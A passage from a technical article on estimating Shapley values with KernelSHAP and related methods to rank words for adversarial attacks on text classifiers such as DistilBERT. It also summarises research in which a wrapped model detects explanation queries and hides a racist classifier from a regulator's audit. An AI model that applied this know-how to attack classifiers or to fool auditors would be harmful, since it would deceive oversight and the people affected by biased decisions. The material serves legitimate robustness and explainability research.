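2. Draw a coalition size $s$ between 1 and $M-1$, with probability proportional to $1/(s(M-s))$.
3. Pick $s$ of the $M$ words at random and make the others absent.
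4. Query the victim on the result and record its output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then fit the coefficients by least squares, subject to the constraint on their sum.

The probabilities in step 2 come from the Shapley kernel. Multiplying the weight of one coalition by the number of coalitions of that size cancels the binomial coefficient and leaves $(M-1)/(s(M-s))$. Coalitions with high weights are already more likely to be drawn, so the regression in step 5 weights every draw equally.

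With 20 words, about 30% of the draws fall on the 40 coalitions that have a single word present or a single word absent. Only 2.8% fall on the coalitions of ten words, which are far more numerous. In a sample of 200, about 59 draws would land on those 40 coalitions and hit only about 31 different ones. Storing the outputs avoids querying the victim again for the repeats, as long as it always gives the same output for the same text.

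The regression has a unique solution only if the sample contains at least $M-1$ sufficiently different coalitions. For 20 words, that means 19 queries plus the two in step 1, the same total as for deletion scores. But with a sample this small, the scores depend heavily on which coalitions are chosen. For "Superb moving debut", two coalitions are enough. If they are "superb" and "superb debut", the fitted coefficients are 0.40 for "superb", 0.10 for "debut" and 0.05 for "moving". If they are "moving" and "moving debut", the coefficients are 0.40 for "moving" and 0.05 for "superb". The true value for both words is 0.225.

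Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP's sampling on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 out of 100. They estimated the score of one feature 200 times at each sample size and plotted the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations for an accurate estimate than Shapley sampling values, an older method that estimates each feature's average marginal contribution separately. The advantage was largest when the regression included a lasso penalty. The second tree is nearly ideal for the lasso because 97 of its features have no effect, and few sentences have such a large share of irrelevant words. The experiment also followed only one feature per tree, so it doesn't show how the estimates would order the features.

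### Bias and variance

A sampled score can be biased, meaning that its average over many runs differs from the true value, or have high variance, meaning that individual runs scatter widely around that average. Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP is consistent, so its estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. They could not determine whether it is biased for a finite sample, because the solution multiplies an estimate of $b$, which summarises the victim's outputs, by the inverse of an estimate of $A$, which depends only on the coalitions drawn. Both estimates come from the same sample, which makes the average of their product hard to calculate.

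Covert and Lee built a provably unbiased variant of KernelSHAP. It computes $A$ exactly, which requires no model queries, and uses the sample only to estimate $b$. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction of a model trained on census income data. In both versions, almost all the error came from variance, and the original had far lower variance.

The original estimator probably does better because the chance errors in $A$ and $b$ come from the same coalitions and partly cancel. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that if the victim model were exactly additive, with no overlap between words, the original would be exact as soon as its solution was unique. The unbiased variant would still vary from run to run. Mayer and Wüthrich also answer the open question about bias, though on a technicality. The original estimator has no well-defined average to compare with the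 true value, because any finite sample may leave the solution undetermined.

Mayer and Wüthrich also show that for large samples the estimates follow a normal distribution, with variance proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of draws. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many draws. They derive a formula for the standard error of each score, and in their simulation it was already accurate with 256 draws. However, that simulation had only four features, and so only 14 coalitions between the empty and the full one, nearly all of which come up many times in 256 draws. Most coalitions of a 20-word sentence would never come up in that many draws, so the formula may need a larger sample before it is reliable.

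Covert and Lee also propose a stopping rule. It estimates the standard deviation of every score and ends the run when the largest standard deviation is below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The same calculation forecasts how many more draws the run will need.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee's simplest improvement is to query the complement of every coalition drawn. If the program draws "superb", it also queries "moving debut". They measured how many samples each estimator needed to reach the same error, on 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table scales these sample counts so that the fastest estimator is 1.

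| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased variant | 380.6 | 176.5 | 17,437.4 | 90.4 |
| Unbiased variant, paired | 128.6 | 90.6 | 422.2 | 40.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Covert and Lee report a ninefold speedup from pairing, which is the average of the four figures in the KernelSHAP row. The individual speedups range from 2.5 to 13.7 times, and none of the datasets contains text.

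The three-word review shows why pairing helps. The pair "superb" and "moving debut" is enough to give "superb" a score of exactly 0.225. The pair "moving" and "superb debut" does the same for "moving", and the constraint on the sum leaves 0.10 for "debut". Six queries, including the empty and full reviews, therefore recover the exact Shapley values without querying the other two coalitions.

This works because the only joint effect in the review is between two words. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is exact for any value function whose joint effects involve at most two features, once the solution is unique. For a 20-word sentence, that would take 19 pairs and the two fixed queries, or 40 queries in all. When joint effects involve at most two words, a word's Shapley value is the average of its deletion score and what it adds to the empty text.

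If the sample consists of the $M$ coalitions that lack one word each, the fitted coefficients equal the deletion scores plus the same constant for every word, so they rank the words exactly as the deletion scores that attacks already use do. Adding the complements, which are the $M$ single-word coalitions, also takes into account how each word acts alone, which moves "debut" from first place to last.

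Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing helps for joint effects of any size. They split the value function into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. Only the odd part determines the Shapley values. When samples are paired, the regression separates into independent fits for the two parts, so the even part no longer adds noise to the scores.

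Pairing doesn't always reduce the error, because it halves the number of independent draws. If the two outputs add up to the same value in every pair, the second query adds no information to the regression. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) derive the exact condition under which pairing helps the unbiased variant. Pairing always helps when the value function never changes sign, as with a probability, but it may increase the error when outputs can be positive or negative, as with log-odds.

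This contradicts a remark in Covert and Lee's appendix that pairing lowers the variance of each score for every value function. The appendix proves a condition on the sampled quantity $b$, but the condition does not carry over to the scores, which are combinations of the entries of $b$.

### Newer estimators

Recent methods change which coalitions the program draws, or fit something richer than a linear model to the outputs.

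LeverageSHAP, the estimator from the 2024 paper on leverage scores, draws every coalition size equally often. A leverage score measures how strongly one row of data can influence a regression. For 20 words, the share of draws with only one word present or only one absent falls from 30% in KernelSHAP to 11%. The regression reweights the draws to correct for the change in sampling. Li and colleagues analyse a compromise that draws size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(M-s)}$, which gives a share of 18%. For the unbiased variant, they prove that the number of queries the compromise needs to reach a given error and confidence is at most proportional to the number of features. Their bounds for the other two distributions contain an extra factor of $\log M$.

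These guarantees cover the worst possible value function, so they require very large numbers of queries. For a 20-word sentence, the bound for the compromise requires about 46,000 queries to guarantee with 95% confidence that the whole list of scores is within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from the true values. This figure assumes that the victim's probabilities are shifted to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which doesn't affect the Shapley values. Real classifiers usually need far fewer queries, but the bound doesn't help an attacker choose between 200 and 500.

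PolySHAP adds joint terms for groups of words to the regression and then computes the Shapley values of the fitted model. The number of terms grows quickly with group size, and the regression time grows with the square of the number of terms. Under paired sampling, adding every two-word term doesn't change the estimates, because those terms affect only the even part, so PolySHAP needs groups of at least three words to improve them.

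Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, avoids most of these terms. It queries a paired sample and trains a set of small decision trees to predict the victim's outputs. It then uses the trees to identify the most important joint effects in the odd part, fits a regression with one term per word and one for each of these effects, and returns the regression's Shapley values. In its standard setting, OddSHAP fits the regression only if it has at least ten queries per word. With fewer, it returns the Shapley values of the trees. A 20-word sentence would therefore need 200 queries, more than the 166 that an entire TextFooler attack on short film reviews took on average.

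One of the eight benchmarks in that paper uses text. The model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and it predicts the sentiment of 14-token excerpts from film reviews. Fumagalli and colleagues could compute the true Shapley values because 14 tokens have only 16,384 coalitions. Each estimator in the table had 1,440 queries. The last column gives the square root of the error, which is roughly the typical mistake in one token's score.

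| Estimator | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 0.00075 | 0.027 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.025 |
| PolySHAP with groups of up to three | 0.000080 | 0.009 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.009 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.007 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.006 |

RegressionMSR, which did best, also trains decision trees on the outputs, then reuses the sample to correct the trees' errors. PolySHAP did no better than LeverageSHAP on text, although it reduced the error about a thousandfold on a table of real-estate data. OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight benchmarks. In a separate test with 10,000 queries, its error was at least 6 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every benchmark reported, and 62 times lower on a cancer dataset. For a 14-token text, though, 10,000 queries cover well over half of all coalitions.

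Language models seem to be harder for these methods than decision trees. One competing estimator assumes there are no joint effects of five or more features. It was among the most accurate on several tree models, but on DistilBERT its error was about 20 times LeverageSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that large joint effects are mostly negligible in trees but not in deep networks. So the exact result for two-word effects is only a rough guide to how well pairing works on a sentence.

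Li and colleagues designed Adalina to use little memory and to estimate a whole family of values that includes the Shapley value. It keeps a running average of the victim's outputs and subtracts it from each output, which lowers the variance. They tested it only on decision trees with 32 to 3,072 features, and found that unbiased KernelSHAP can be significantly better for estimating the Shapley value itself. Memory is hardly a concern with 20 words, so Adalina offers little benefit for word ranking.

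Even the text benchmark used far more queries than most attacks can make. Deletion scores for 14 tokens take 15 queries, and the benchmark's 1,440 is 96 times as many. Whether such a ranking could justify the extra queries depends on how well the scores predict which words to replace.

### Accurate scores and a stable order

A word ranking uses only the order of the scores. An error of a given size can reverse the order of two words whose true scores are close together, but not of two whose scores are far enough apart. Papers on the estimators report squared error, or the number of samples needed to reach a given squared error, but not how often repeated runs give the same highest-scoring word or the same top five.

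The normal approximation gives a rough estimate. Suppose two words have true scores of 0.12 and 0.11, and that with 200 queries the estimated difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.02. These numbers are invented, and the rest of the table is calculated from them.

| Queries | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong order in one run | Chance that two runs disagree |
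|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 31% | 43% |
| 800 | 0.01 | 16% | 27% |
| 3,200 | 0.005 | 2% | 4% |

If the gap were half as wide, it would take four times as many queries to get the same chances. By the same reasoning, two tokens in the DistilBERT benchmark whose scores differ by 0.01 would come out in the wrong order in about one LeverageSHAP run in five, if their errors are normal and independent. The errors can't be fully independent, because the scores always add up to the same total. When one score is too high, others must be too low.

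Covert and Lee's stopping rule does not prevent such swaps, because it compares the noise only with the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the scores span 0.30, the rule allows a standard deviation of 0.003. Two words whose scores differ by 0.002 could still swap places in almost a third of runs. An attacker who cares about the order would do better to compare the noise with the gaps between neighbouring scores, at least near the top of the list.

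Mayer and Wüthrich give an example in which the estimates reverse the ranking of two features, though they use a permutation method instead of KernelSHAP. Two features of a made-up function have exact Shapley values of 0.60 and 0.78. Their estimates from one random order of the features and its reverse are 1.48 and 0.34, respectively.

Deletion scores have no sampling noise, so they produce the same ranking every time if the victim is deterministic. That ranking can still be wrong. For example, "debut" would come first in "Superb moving debut" on every run. Fixing the random seed also makes a KernelSHAP ranking repeatable, but it only hides the noise. Swaps between words with nearly equal scores may not matter much to an attacker. Errors are more serious when the sample is so small that a minor word ranks above an important one.

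*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP with a small sample to estimate how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect whether a language model answers a multiple-choice question correctly. It sampled 200 coalitions per question, or about two per adjective, and each output was either 1 or 0. Malmqvist ranked the adjectives by the average absolute value of their scores and found almost no correlation between the rankings for models from different developers, such as 0.123 between phi-3 and Llama-3-70b. Malmqvist interprets this to mean that each model family responds to different words. That may be true, but noise would also push the correlation towards zero. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because positive and negative errors don't cancel when the scores are absolute values. Comparing two runs on the same model would have shown how much of the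 disagreement was noise.

### Software defaults

The Python library SHAP implements KernelSHAP in a class named KernelExplainer. By default, it draws $2M + 2048$ samples for a sentence of $M$ words. For a 20-word sentence this is 2,088 samples, about 100 times as many queries as deletion scores need. A sentence of 11 words has only 2,048 coalitions, so the default covers all of them, and sampling is needed only for sentences of 12 or more words. The software may also fill in the absent words from several background examples and average the outputs, which multiplies the number of queries.

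Another default directly affects word rankings. Since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer has used a lasso to select the top ten features. As with LIME's limit, the other words get a score of zero unless the user raises the limit, so by default at least ten words in a 20-word sentence score zero.

Older versions instead used a statistical criterion to select features when the sample covered less than 20% of all coalitions, and applied no penalty otherwise. With the default sample size, selection began at 14 words, but the number of words kept could vary. Two studies that ran KernelSHAP with default settings may therefore have produced different rankings from the same victim model and the same sentence. The R package *kernelshap* has different defaults. It returns exact values for up to eight features, and beyond that combines exact calculations with paired sampling.

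"SHAP scores" reported for text may not come from KernelSHAP. Lundberg and Lee's original paper also included other algorithms, such as Deep SHAP, which works backwards through the layers of a neural network and so needs access to its internals. The SHAP library's main interface chooses an algorithm automatically unless the user names one, and its options include permutation, partition and exact methods but not KernelSHAP.

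For text, the library appears to choose the partition method automatically, though its interface documentation doesn't say so explicitly. The clearest statement is in a Chinese programmer's notes on the blogging site CSDN, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, which describe it as the explainer used with transformer language models. This is weak evidence, but a researcher can check which method was chosen by printing the type of the explainer object that the library returns.

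The permutation method estimates the same Shapley values as KernelSHAP. It adds the features one at a time in a random order, then again in the reverse order. Mayer and Wüthrich found neither method clearly better. In a test with ten features, the permutation method had less variance per sample, but KernelSHAP did better per query. Each permutation sample took 20 queries, while each KernelSHAP sample, a pair of coalitions, took 2.

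The partition method arranges the words in a tree and, according to the SHAP documentation, computes Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but take the grouping into account. It adds or removes the words in a branch together, then divides the credit within the branch. If the tree is balanced, the number of queries needed for exact Owen values grows with the square of the sentence length, while the number needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially.

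Shapley and Owen values can rank words differently. Suppose three words raise a probability by 0.60, but only when all three are present. Their Shapley values are 0.20 each. If the tree groups the first two words and leaves the third by itself, the Owen values are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. The third word ranks first only because of its position in the tree.

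## What it means for a word to be absent

With enough queries, KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values for whatever value function $v(S)$ it is given. Computing $v(S)$ requires the victim model's output for a text with some words missing, but a text classifier accepts only complete texts, so the researcher has to choose what to send instead. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, therefore divide KernelSHAP into the regression and a method for estimating $v(S)$. More queries reduce the sampling error in the regression, but they can't correct an unsuitable $v(S)$.

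### Lundberg and Lee's chain of approximations

Lundberg and Lee treat an absent word as an unknown one. They define $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, the victim's average output over all inputs that agree with the original on the features in $S$. Because this is hard to compute, they offer two optional simplifications:

$$E[f(z)\mid z_S] \;\approx\; E_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z_S, z_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f\bigl(z_S, E[z_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

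Here $f$ is the victim model, $z_S$ stands for the words that are present and $z_{\bar S}$ for the absent ones.

When "not" is absent from the sentence "I do not like it", the conditional expectation averages the victim's output over every text of the form "I do … like it", weighting each text by how often it occurs. This assumes a definite population of texts. The words that fill the gap would differ between film reviews and everyday conversation, so the two populations would give different values of $v(S)$.

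The first simplification assumes that features are independent. It replaces absent words with words from other texts, regardless of the surrounding words, so the victim model might receive "I do Tuesday like it". If several words are absent, their replacements can all come from the same text and fit one another, but they may not fit the remaining words. Few kinds of data violate independence as badly as sentences, because grammar alone rules out most words in any gap.

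The second simplification assumes that the victim model is linear. It replaces the average of many outputs with a single output for an average input, and the two are equal only when that assumption holds or by coincidence. The input is averaged using the vectors that represent words inside the model, since words themselves cannot be averaged. In a linear model, however, "not" could not reverse the effect of "like".

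Lundberg and Lee say that LIME's way of removing features is equivalent to this last step. For a model that reads a text as a list of word counts, LIME sets the count of an absent word to zero. Zero is close to the average count for most words, because most texts don't contain them, but not for a word like "the".

### Four ways to remove a word

Researchers can delete the word or replace it with a placeholder token, a word from a background text, or a plausible filler from a language model. The table shows what the victim model might receive when "not" is absent from "I do not like it", with "We had a great time" as the background text.

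| Method | Text sent to the victim | Queries per coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | I do like it | 1 |
| Mask token | I do (mask) like it | 1 |
| Background text | I do a like it | 1 per background text |
| Sampled filler | I do really like it, I do not like it, … | 1 per filler |

Deleting a word shortens the text and shifts every later word. It often breaks the grammar, but here it produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

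Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the text's length and the positions of the other words. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask token in an attack on models that classify linked documents. It starts from the full text and measures how much the output falls as more words are masked, which it contrasts with the traditional method of adding words. Both methods give the same scores, because the Shapley formula gives equal weight to masking a word after $s$ others and to adding it after $s$ others, so reversing the process only reorders the terms of the sum.

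A mask token is not necessarily neutral. BERT-like models learn during pre-training that it marks a word to predict, but a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary reviews may never have been trained to classify text containing one. If an unknown-word token stood for rare names and misspellings in the training data, the classifier may have learned to associate that token with the kinds of text that contain them.

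*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the scores from a single background input Baseline Shapley. These scores explain the difference between the model's output on the original input and its output on that background. With "A dull film" as the background for "Superb moving debut", the coalition containing only "superb" becomes "Superb dull film", and "moving" gets credit partly for replacing "dull". Averaging over many backgrounds makes the scores depend less on any one of them.

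Filling in absent words with a language model comes closest to the conditional expectation that Lundberg and Lee started from, but it takes many queries. In their experiments on tables of numbers, Aas and colleagues averaged over 1,000 samples for each coalition. At that rate, 200 coalitions of words from a sentence would take 200,000 queries.

Every method must also assign an output to the empty text, which may be an empty string or a row of masks. This output doesn't affect a ranking by signed scores, even though it can look arbitrary. It enters every word's Shapley value with the same multiplier, $-1/M$, so changing it shifts all the scores by the same amount.

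### A negated sentence

Deletion and sampled fillers can rank the words of "I do not like it" in opposite orders. The probabilities of "negative" below are invented. To keep the example small, only "not" and "like" can be absent.

| Words present | Deletion | Sampled filler |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| not | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| like | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| not, like | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Shapley value of "not"** | **0.55** | **0.145** |
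| **Shapley value of "like"** | **−0.10** | **0.205** |

The two methods disagree most when only "like" is present. Deletion gives "I do like it", which the classifier classifies as positive with near certainty. A language model filling the gap in "I do … like it" will often insert "not", the word that is supposed to be absent. If it inserts "not" nine times in ten and "really" the other time, the average probability of "negative" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

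"Not" ranks far above "like" with deletion, but "like" comes first with fillers because the rest of the sentence already makes "not" easy to guess. Deletion measures how removing the word changes the output, whereas the filler method measures how much information the word adds that a reader couldn't have guessed. Researchers who use Shapley values disagree about which of these a score should measure.

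### Conditional and interventional value functions

A conditional value function fills in absent features with values that are likely given the features present. An interventional value function, also called marginal, draws those values without regard to the features present. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that Lundberg and Lee defined KernelSHAP with a conditional value function, but the algorithm computes an interventional one. This raises the question of whether the algorithm is a rough approximation to the definition or an improvement on it.

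Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional scores are an improvement on conditional ones. In their main example, the model's output equals its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal. The same can happen with words. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Kong" and 0 otherwise, and never looks at "Hong". Half the texts in the population contain "Hong Kong", and the rest contain neither word. For a text with both words, the conditional scores are 0.25 each, because seeing "Hong" is enough to infer "Kong". The interventional scores are 0.50 for "Kong" and 0 for "Hong", because replacing "Hong" would not change the classifier's output.

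Janzing and colleagues justify the interventional scores by treating the inputs of a program as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, even if the things they represent usually occur together. The fillers should therefore be drawn from the distribution of the absent inputs without conditioning on the inputs that are present. On this view, KernelSHAP would get worse if it estimated the conditional expectation more accurately.

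An auditor may still want to credit a feature the model never uses. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, where a lender's decisions depend on neighbourhood, which is a proxy for race. A conditional value function can assign race a score in this case, unlike an interventional one.

Aas and colleagues defend the conditional version for a different reason. They argue that KernelSHAP's independence assumption leads to wrong explanations. They kept the regression but replaced the fillers with samples that take the present features into account. On simulated data with ten features, their best method reduced the mean absolute error from 1.182 to 0.199. In a test with three features and a linear model, every alternative they tried beat the original KernelSHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. For one person in a mortgage dataset, the same group of features reduced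 the estimated risk of default the most according to the original method but increased it the most according to theirs.

These experiments show that the choice matters, but they can't show which option is right, because Aas and colleagues defined the true scores as the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues would say that the new estimates are closer to the wrong target. In the linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, however strongly the features correlate. Many people would call that the correct explanation of a linear model, but it counts as an error in this comparison.

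Sundararajan and Najmi also reject conditional scores, partly because sparse data can give every feature the same score. If no other example in the dataset shares any feature value with the input, knowing one feature identifies the input completely. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders makes the scores equal. In their diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements produced this result. Before the noise was added, the conditional scores had given credit to seven features that the model did not use.

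Text is sparse in a similar way. Many reviews contain "superb", but few contain "superb", "moving" and "debut" together, so as more words have to match, soon only the review being explained is left. A language model avoids this by generalising from similar texts. Sundararajan and Najmi tried a simpler form of smoothing, which averages over examples with nearby values, and found that the scores depended on the amount of smoothing and that there was no clear way to choose that amount. They recommend Baseline Shapley, which needs no distribution but requires a choice of baseline.

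They also object that averaging over backgrounds can give different scores to two features that the model treats alike. In their example, the model adds two independent numbers, each 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input. If the first number is usually 2 and the second usually 1, the second gets the higher score. Janzing and colleagues reply that it should, because the scores explain why the output differs from its average, and an unusual value contributes more to that difference than a common one. In a word ranking, an interventional score can therefore depend on how common a word is in the background texts as well as on how it affects the victim model's output.

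Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. The conditional function requires a separate distribution for every coalition and assigns credit according to patterns in the data that the model may not use. The interventional function evaluates the model on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues discuss a partial remedy for conditional scores from Frye and colleagues, who average only over the orders in which a known cause comes before its effect, so that a redundant effect gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that the scores then depend on how much causal knowledge the user supplies.

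Later papers have mostly refined the alternatives. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that the interventional scores of Janzing and colleagues ignore real-world causal links between features, and proposes a version that includes them. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares all three and concludes that none is right in itself, because each suits a different question. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise with a value function that depends on both the model's output and the input's probability. A feature the model doesn't use then gets a score of zero only if the probability doesn't depend on it either.

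The terminology remains unsettled too. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes that the popular Python package SHAP mainly estimates the marginal version, while the R package shapr estimates the conditional one. Sarpong and Commey observe that the two are equal only when the features are independent.

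The interventional argument is stronger for choosing which words of a text to alter, because an attacker sets some inputs by hand and leaves the others alone, the situation Janzing and colleagues describe. A conditional score could lead the attacker to change "Hong" when the classifier uses only "Kong". However, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above a relevant one. The proof shows that such models and inputs exist, but does not show that they are common among text classifiers.

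### Unnatural partial sentences

A classifier is trained on whole texts, which does little to make its output sensible on fragments. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Changing the third input alone creates a combination that never occurred in training. The model's output for that combination still affects the scores, even though it may have nothing to do with what the model learned from real data.

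KernelSHAP is more exposed to this problem than the deletion score, which removes only one word at a time. For a 20-word sentence, about 15% of KernelSHAP's draws keep a single word and remove the other 19, and a draw removes half the words on average. If the victim model has a quirk, such as classifying very short or heavily masked texts as negative, it can influence the ranking.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can exploit the problem deliberately. Its example is a hypothetical company that wants to use a racist classifier and hide this from a regulator. The company wraps the classifier in a program that checks whether each input looks real. Inputs that look real go to the racist classifier, and inputs that look like an explanation method's altered copies go to a harmless one. The regulator's method therefore explains mostly the harmless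 classifier.

To build the check, Slack and colleagues altered real records in the same way as LIME or KernelSHAP and trained a random forest to tell the altered records from the originals. They tested the scheme on three datasets about criminal justice and credit. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the hidden classifier used only race and the harmless one used an invented, unrelated feature. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every person in the test data. KernelSHAP was harder to fool, but it still ranked another feature first in 84% of cases. That fell to 67% when the harmless classifier used two invented features.

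Slack and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's resistance to local accuracy, the requirement that the scores add up to a fixed total. This requirement tends to spread the scores over several features when no single one accounts for the prediction. The disguise also changed some of the racist classifier's predictions. The version designed to fool KernelSHAP agreed with the original on only 91% of real COMPAS records, and on 75% in a dataset about crime in different communities.

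None of the three datasets contains text, but partial sentences should be easier to recognise than altered records, because a program can find a mask token with a single comparison. In the COMPAS tests, replacing all absent values with zeros made the deception more effective, and a mask token is also a constant placeholder. The owner of a victim model could therefore try to deceive an attacker in the same way, by detecting the ranking queries and returning misleading probabilities for them.

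Realistic fillers would make the trick harder, because it works only if the program can tell altered inputs from real ones. Slack and colleagues found that the trick needed a fairly accurate check to work against LIME, with an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1) of about 0.8. KernelSHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but hiding race completely took a very accurate check. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the COMPAS experiment to look for a defence. For text, a language model's fillers are the most likely to pass as natural, but the model can also put "not" back into "I do … like it".

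### Choosing the output and the sign

Besides deciding how to remove words, a researcher must choose which number to record, such as a probability or its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Log-odds magnify changes in probability near 0 and 1. Rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and from 0.50 to 0.54 are equal in probability, but the first is about ten times as large in log-odds.

Choosing between probability and log-odds never changes the order of deletion scores. Each score compares the full text with the text missing one word, so the deletion that leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-odds. The choice can change the order of Shapley values, which combine differences from different starting points. Suppose a text has three words. Alone, the first gives a probability of 0.50 and the second gives 0.40. When the third word is added to each, the first gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.95. The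 gap between the first two words' Shapley values is the average of the gaps in these two comparisons, so the first word leads by 0.025 in probability but the second leads by 0.17 in log-odds.

Aas and colleagues suggest that log-odds may be more natural to add up, because partial sums of the scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the output is a probability. They also say that people find log-odds hard to interpret, and they call the choice more practical than mathematical. Sarpong and Commey define the output as the logit, the model's score for one class before it converts the scores into probabilities. With three or more classes, a logit can fall while the probability of the same class rises, if the other logits fall further, so even deletion scores can rank words differently for logits than for probabilities.

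The ranking also depends on which class is scored. Madsen and colleagues give the example "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a negative review to which the model assigns only a 0.18 probability of being negative. For the predicted class, positive, "handsome" presumably has a positive score and "unfulfilling" a negative one. Scoring the correct class instead, as Fan and colleagues do, reverses every sign and therefore the ranking.

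With more than two classes, a researcher can also measure the gap in probability between the predicted class and the runner-up. Suppose the predicted class is "sports" and the runner-up is "business". Deleting one word lowers the probability of "sports" by 0.12 and spreads that amount evenly over ten other topics, including "business". Deleting another word lowers it by 0.10 and moves all of that to "business". The first word ranks higher by the fall in "sports", but deleting it narrows the gap by only 0.132, compared with 0.20 for the second.

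Ranking words by signed score puts those that support the prediction at the top and those that oppose it at the bottom, while ranking by absolute score can put either kind at the top. Aas and colleagues rank by absolute value, which suits a reader who wants to know everything that influenced a prediction. Fan and colleagues select words whose signed score exceeds a threshold, which suits an attack that tries to remove support for the correct class.

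The output for the empty text also affects the ranking when words are ranked by absolute value. Suppose a text has two words, with scores of 0.10 and −0.05. If using a different empty text raises that output by 0.10, both scores fall by 0.05, to 0.05 and −0.10. This reverses the words' order by absolute value but not their signed order.

### Words that the model splits into pieces

Many language models split uncommon words into smaller units, or subwords. To rank words, a program that scores subwords must combine the scores within each word, for example by adding or averaging them. Alternatively, it can treat whole words as the players from the start, so that all the subwords of a word are present or absent together.

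Kumar and colleagues show why these options disagree. They find that, under a conditional value function, counting two features that carry the same information as two players instead of one changes every feature's score, including that of any third feature. Their formulas also apply to the pieces of a word. Suppose a negative review contains "dull" and "schmaltzy", and the model splits "schmaltzy" into "schm" and "altzy", either of which is enough to guess the whole word. Each word alone raises the probability of "negative" by 0.40, and together they raise it by 0.50.

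| Method | dull | schmaltzy | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words as players | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |
| Sum of the pieces' scores | 0.20 | 0.30 | schmaltzy |
| Mean of the pieces' scores | 0.20 | 0.15 | dull |

When the pieces are players, "schm" and "altzy" get 0.15 each, and "dull" loses 0.05 only because the model split the other word. Summing the pieces' scores favours the split word here, while averaging them penalises it and no longer preserves the total of 0.50. Aas and colleagues use sums to combine the scores of correlated features into groups, which at least keeps local accuracy.

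Treating whole words as players means that the victim model never receives half a word and that there are fewer coalitions to sample. If the model splits a 20-word sentence into 26 pieces, using each piece as a player increases the number of coalitions 64-fold, to about 67 million.

A published ranking may not show which units were scored. Fan and colleagues call their units words but obtain them with a tokenizer, the program that splits text for a model, and their formula doesn't specify whether an uncommon word counts as one unit or several.

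## Whether an important word is a good word to attack

Deletion scores and Shapley values both measure how a model's output changes when words are removed, but an attacker who wants to preserve the sentence's meaning has to replace words instead. Papers that use explanation methods to choose which words to attack often ignore this difference. For example, *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) describes replacing words with synonyms "based on information received through XAI [explainable AI] strategies".

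The argument for attacking words in order of their Shapley values needs four premises:

- Replacing a word has about the same effect as removing it.
- The effects of several words add up.
- The order stays right after the first words have changed.
- The ranking saves more queries than it takes to compute.

Each premise fails for some victim models, but an attack can still succeed because it tests its replacements on the victim. A bad ranking wastes queries and leads to more altered words, but it can't make a failed attack look successful.

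### How many words may change

Suppose for now that the attacker can delete words. The model initially gives "Superb moving debut" a 0.85 probability of being "positive", and the table shows the probability that remains when the attacker follows each ranking.

| Words deleted | Shapley order | Deletion order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

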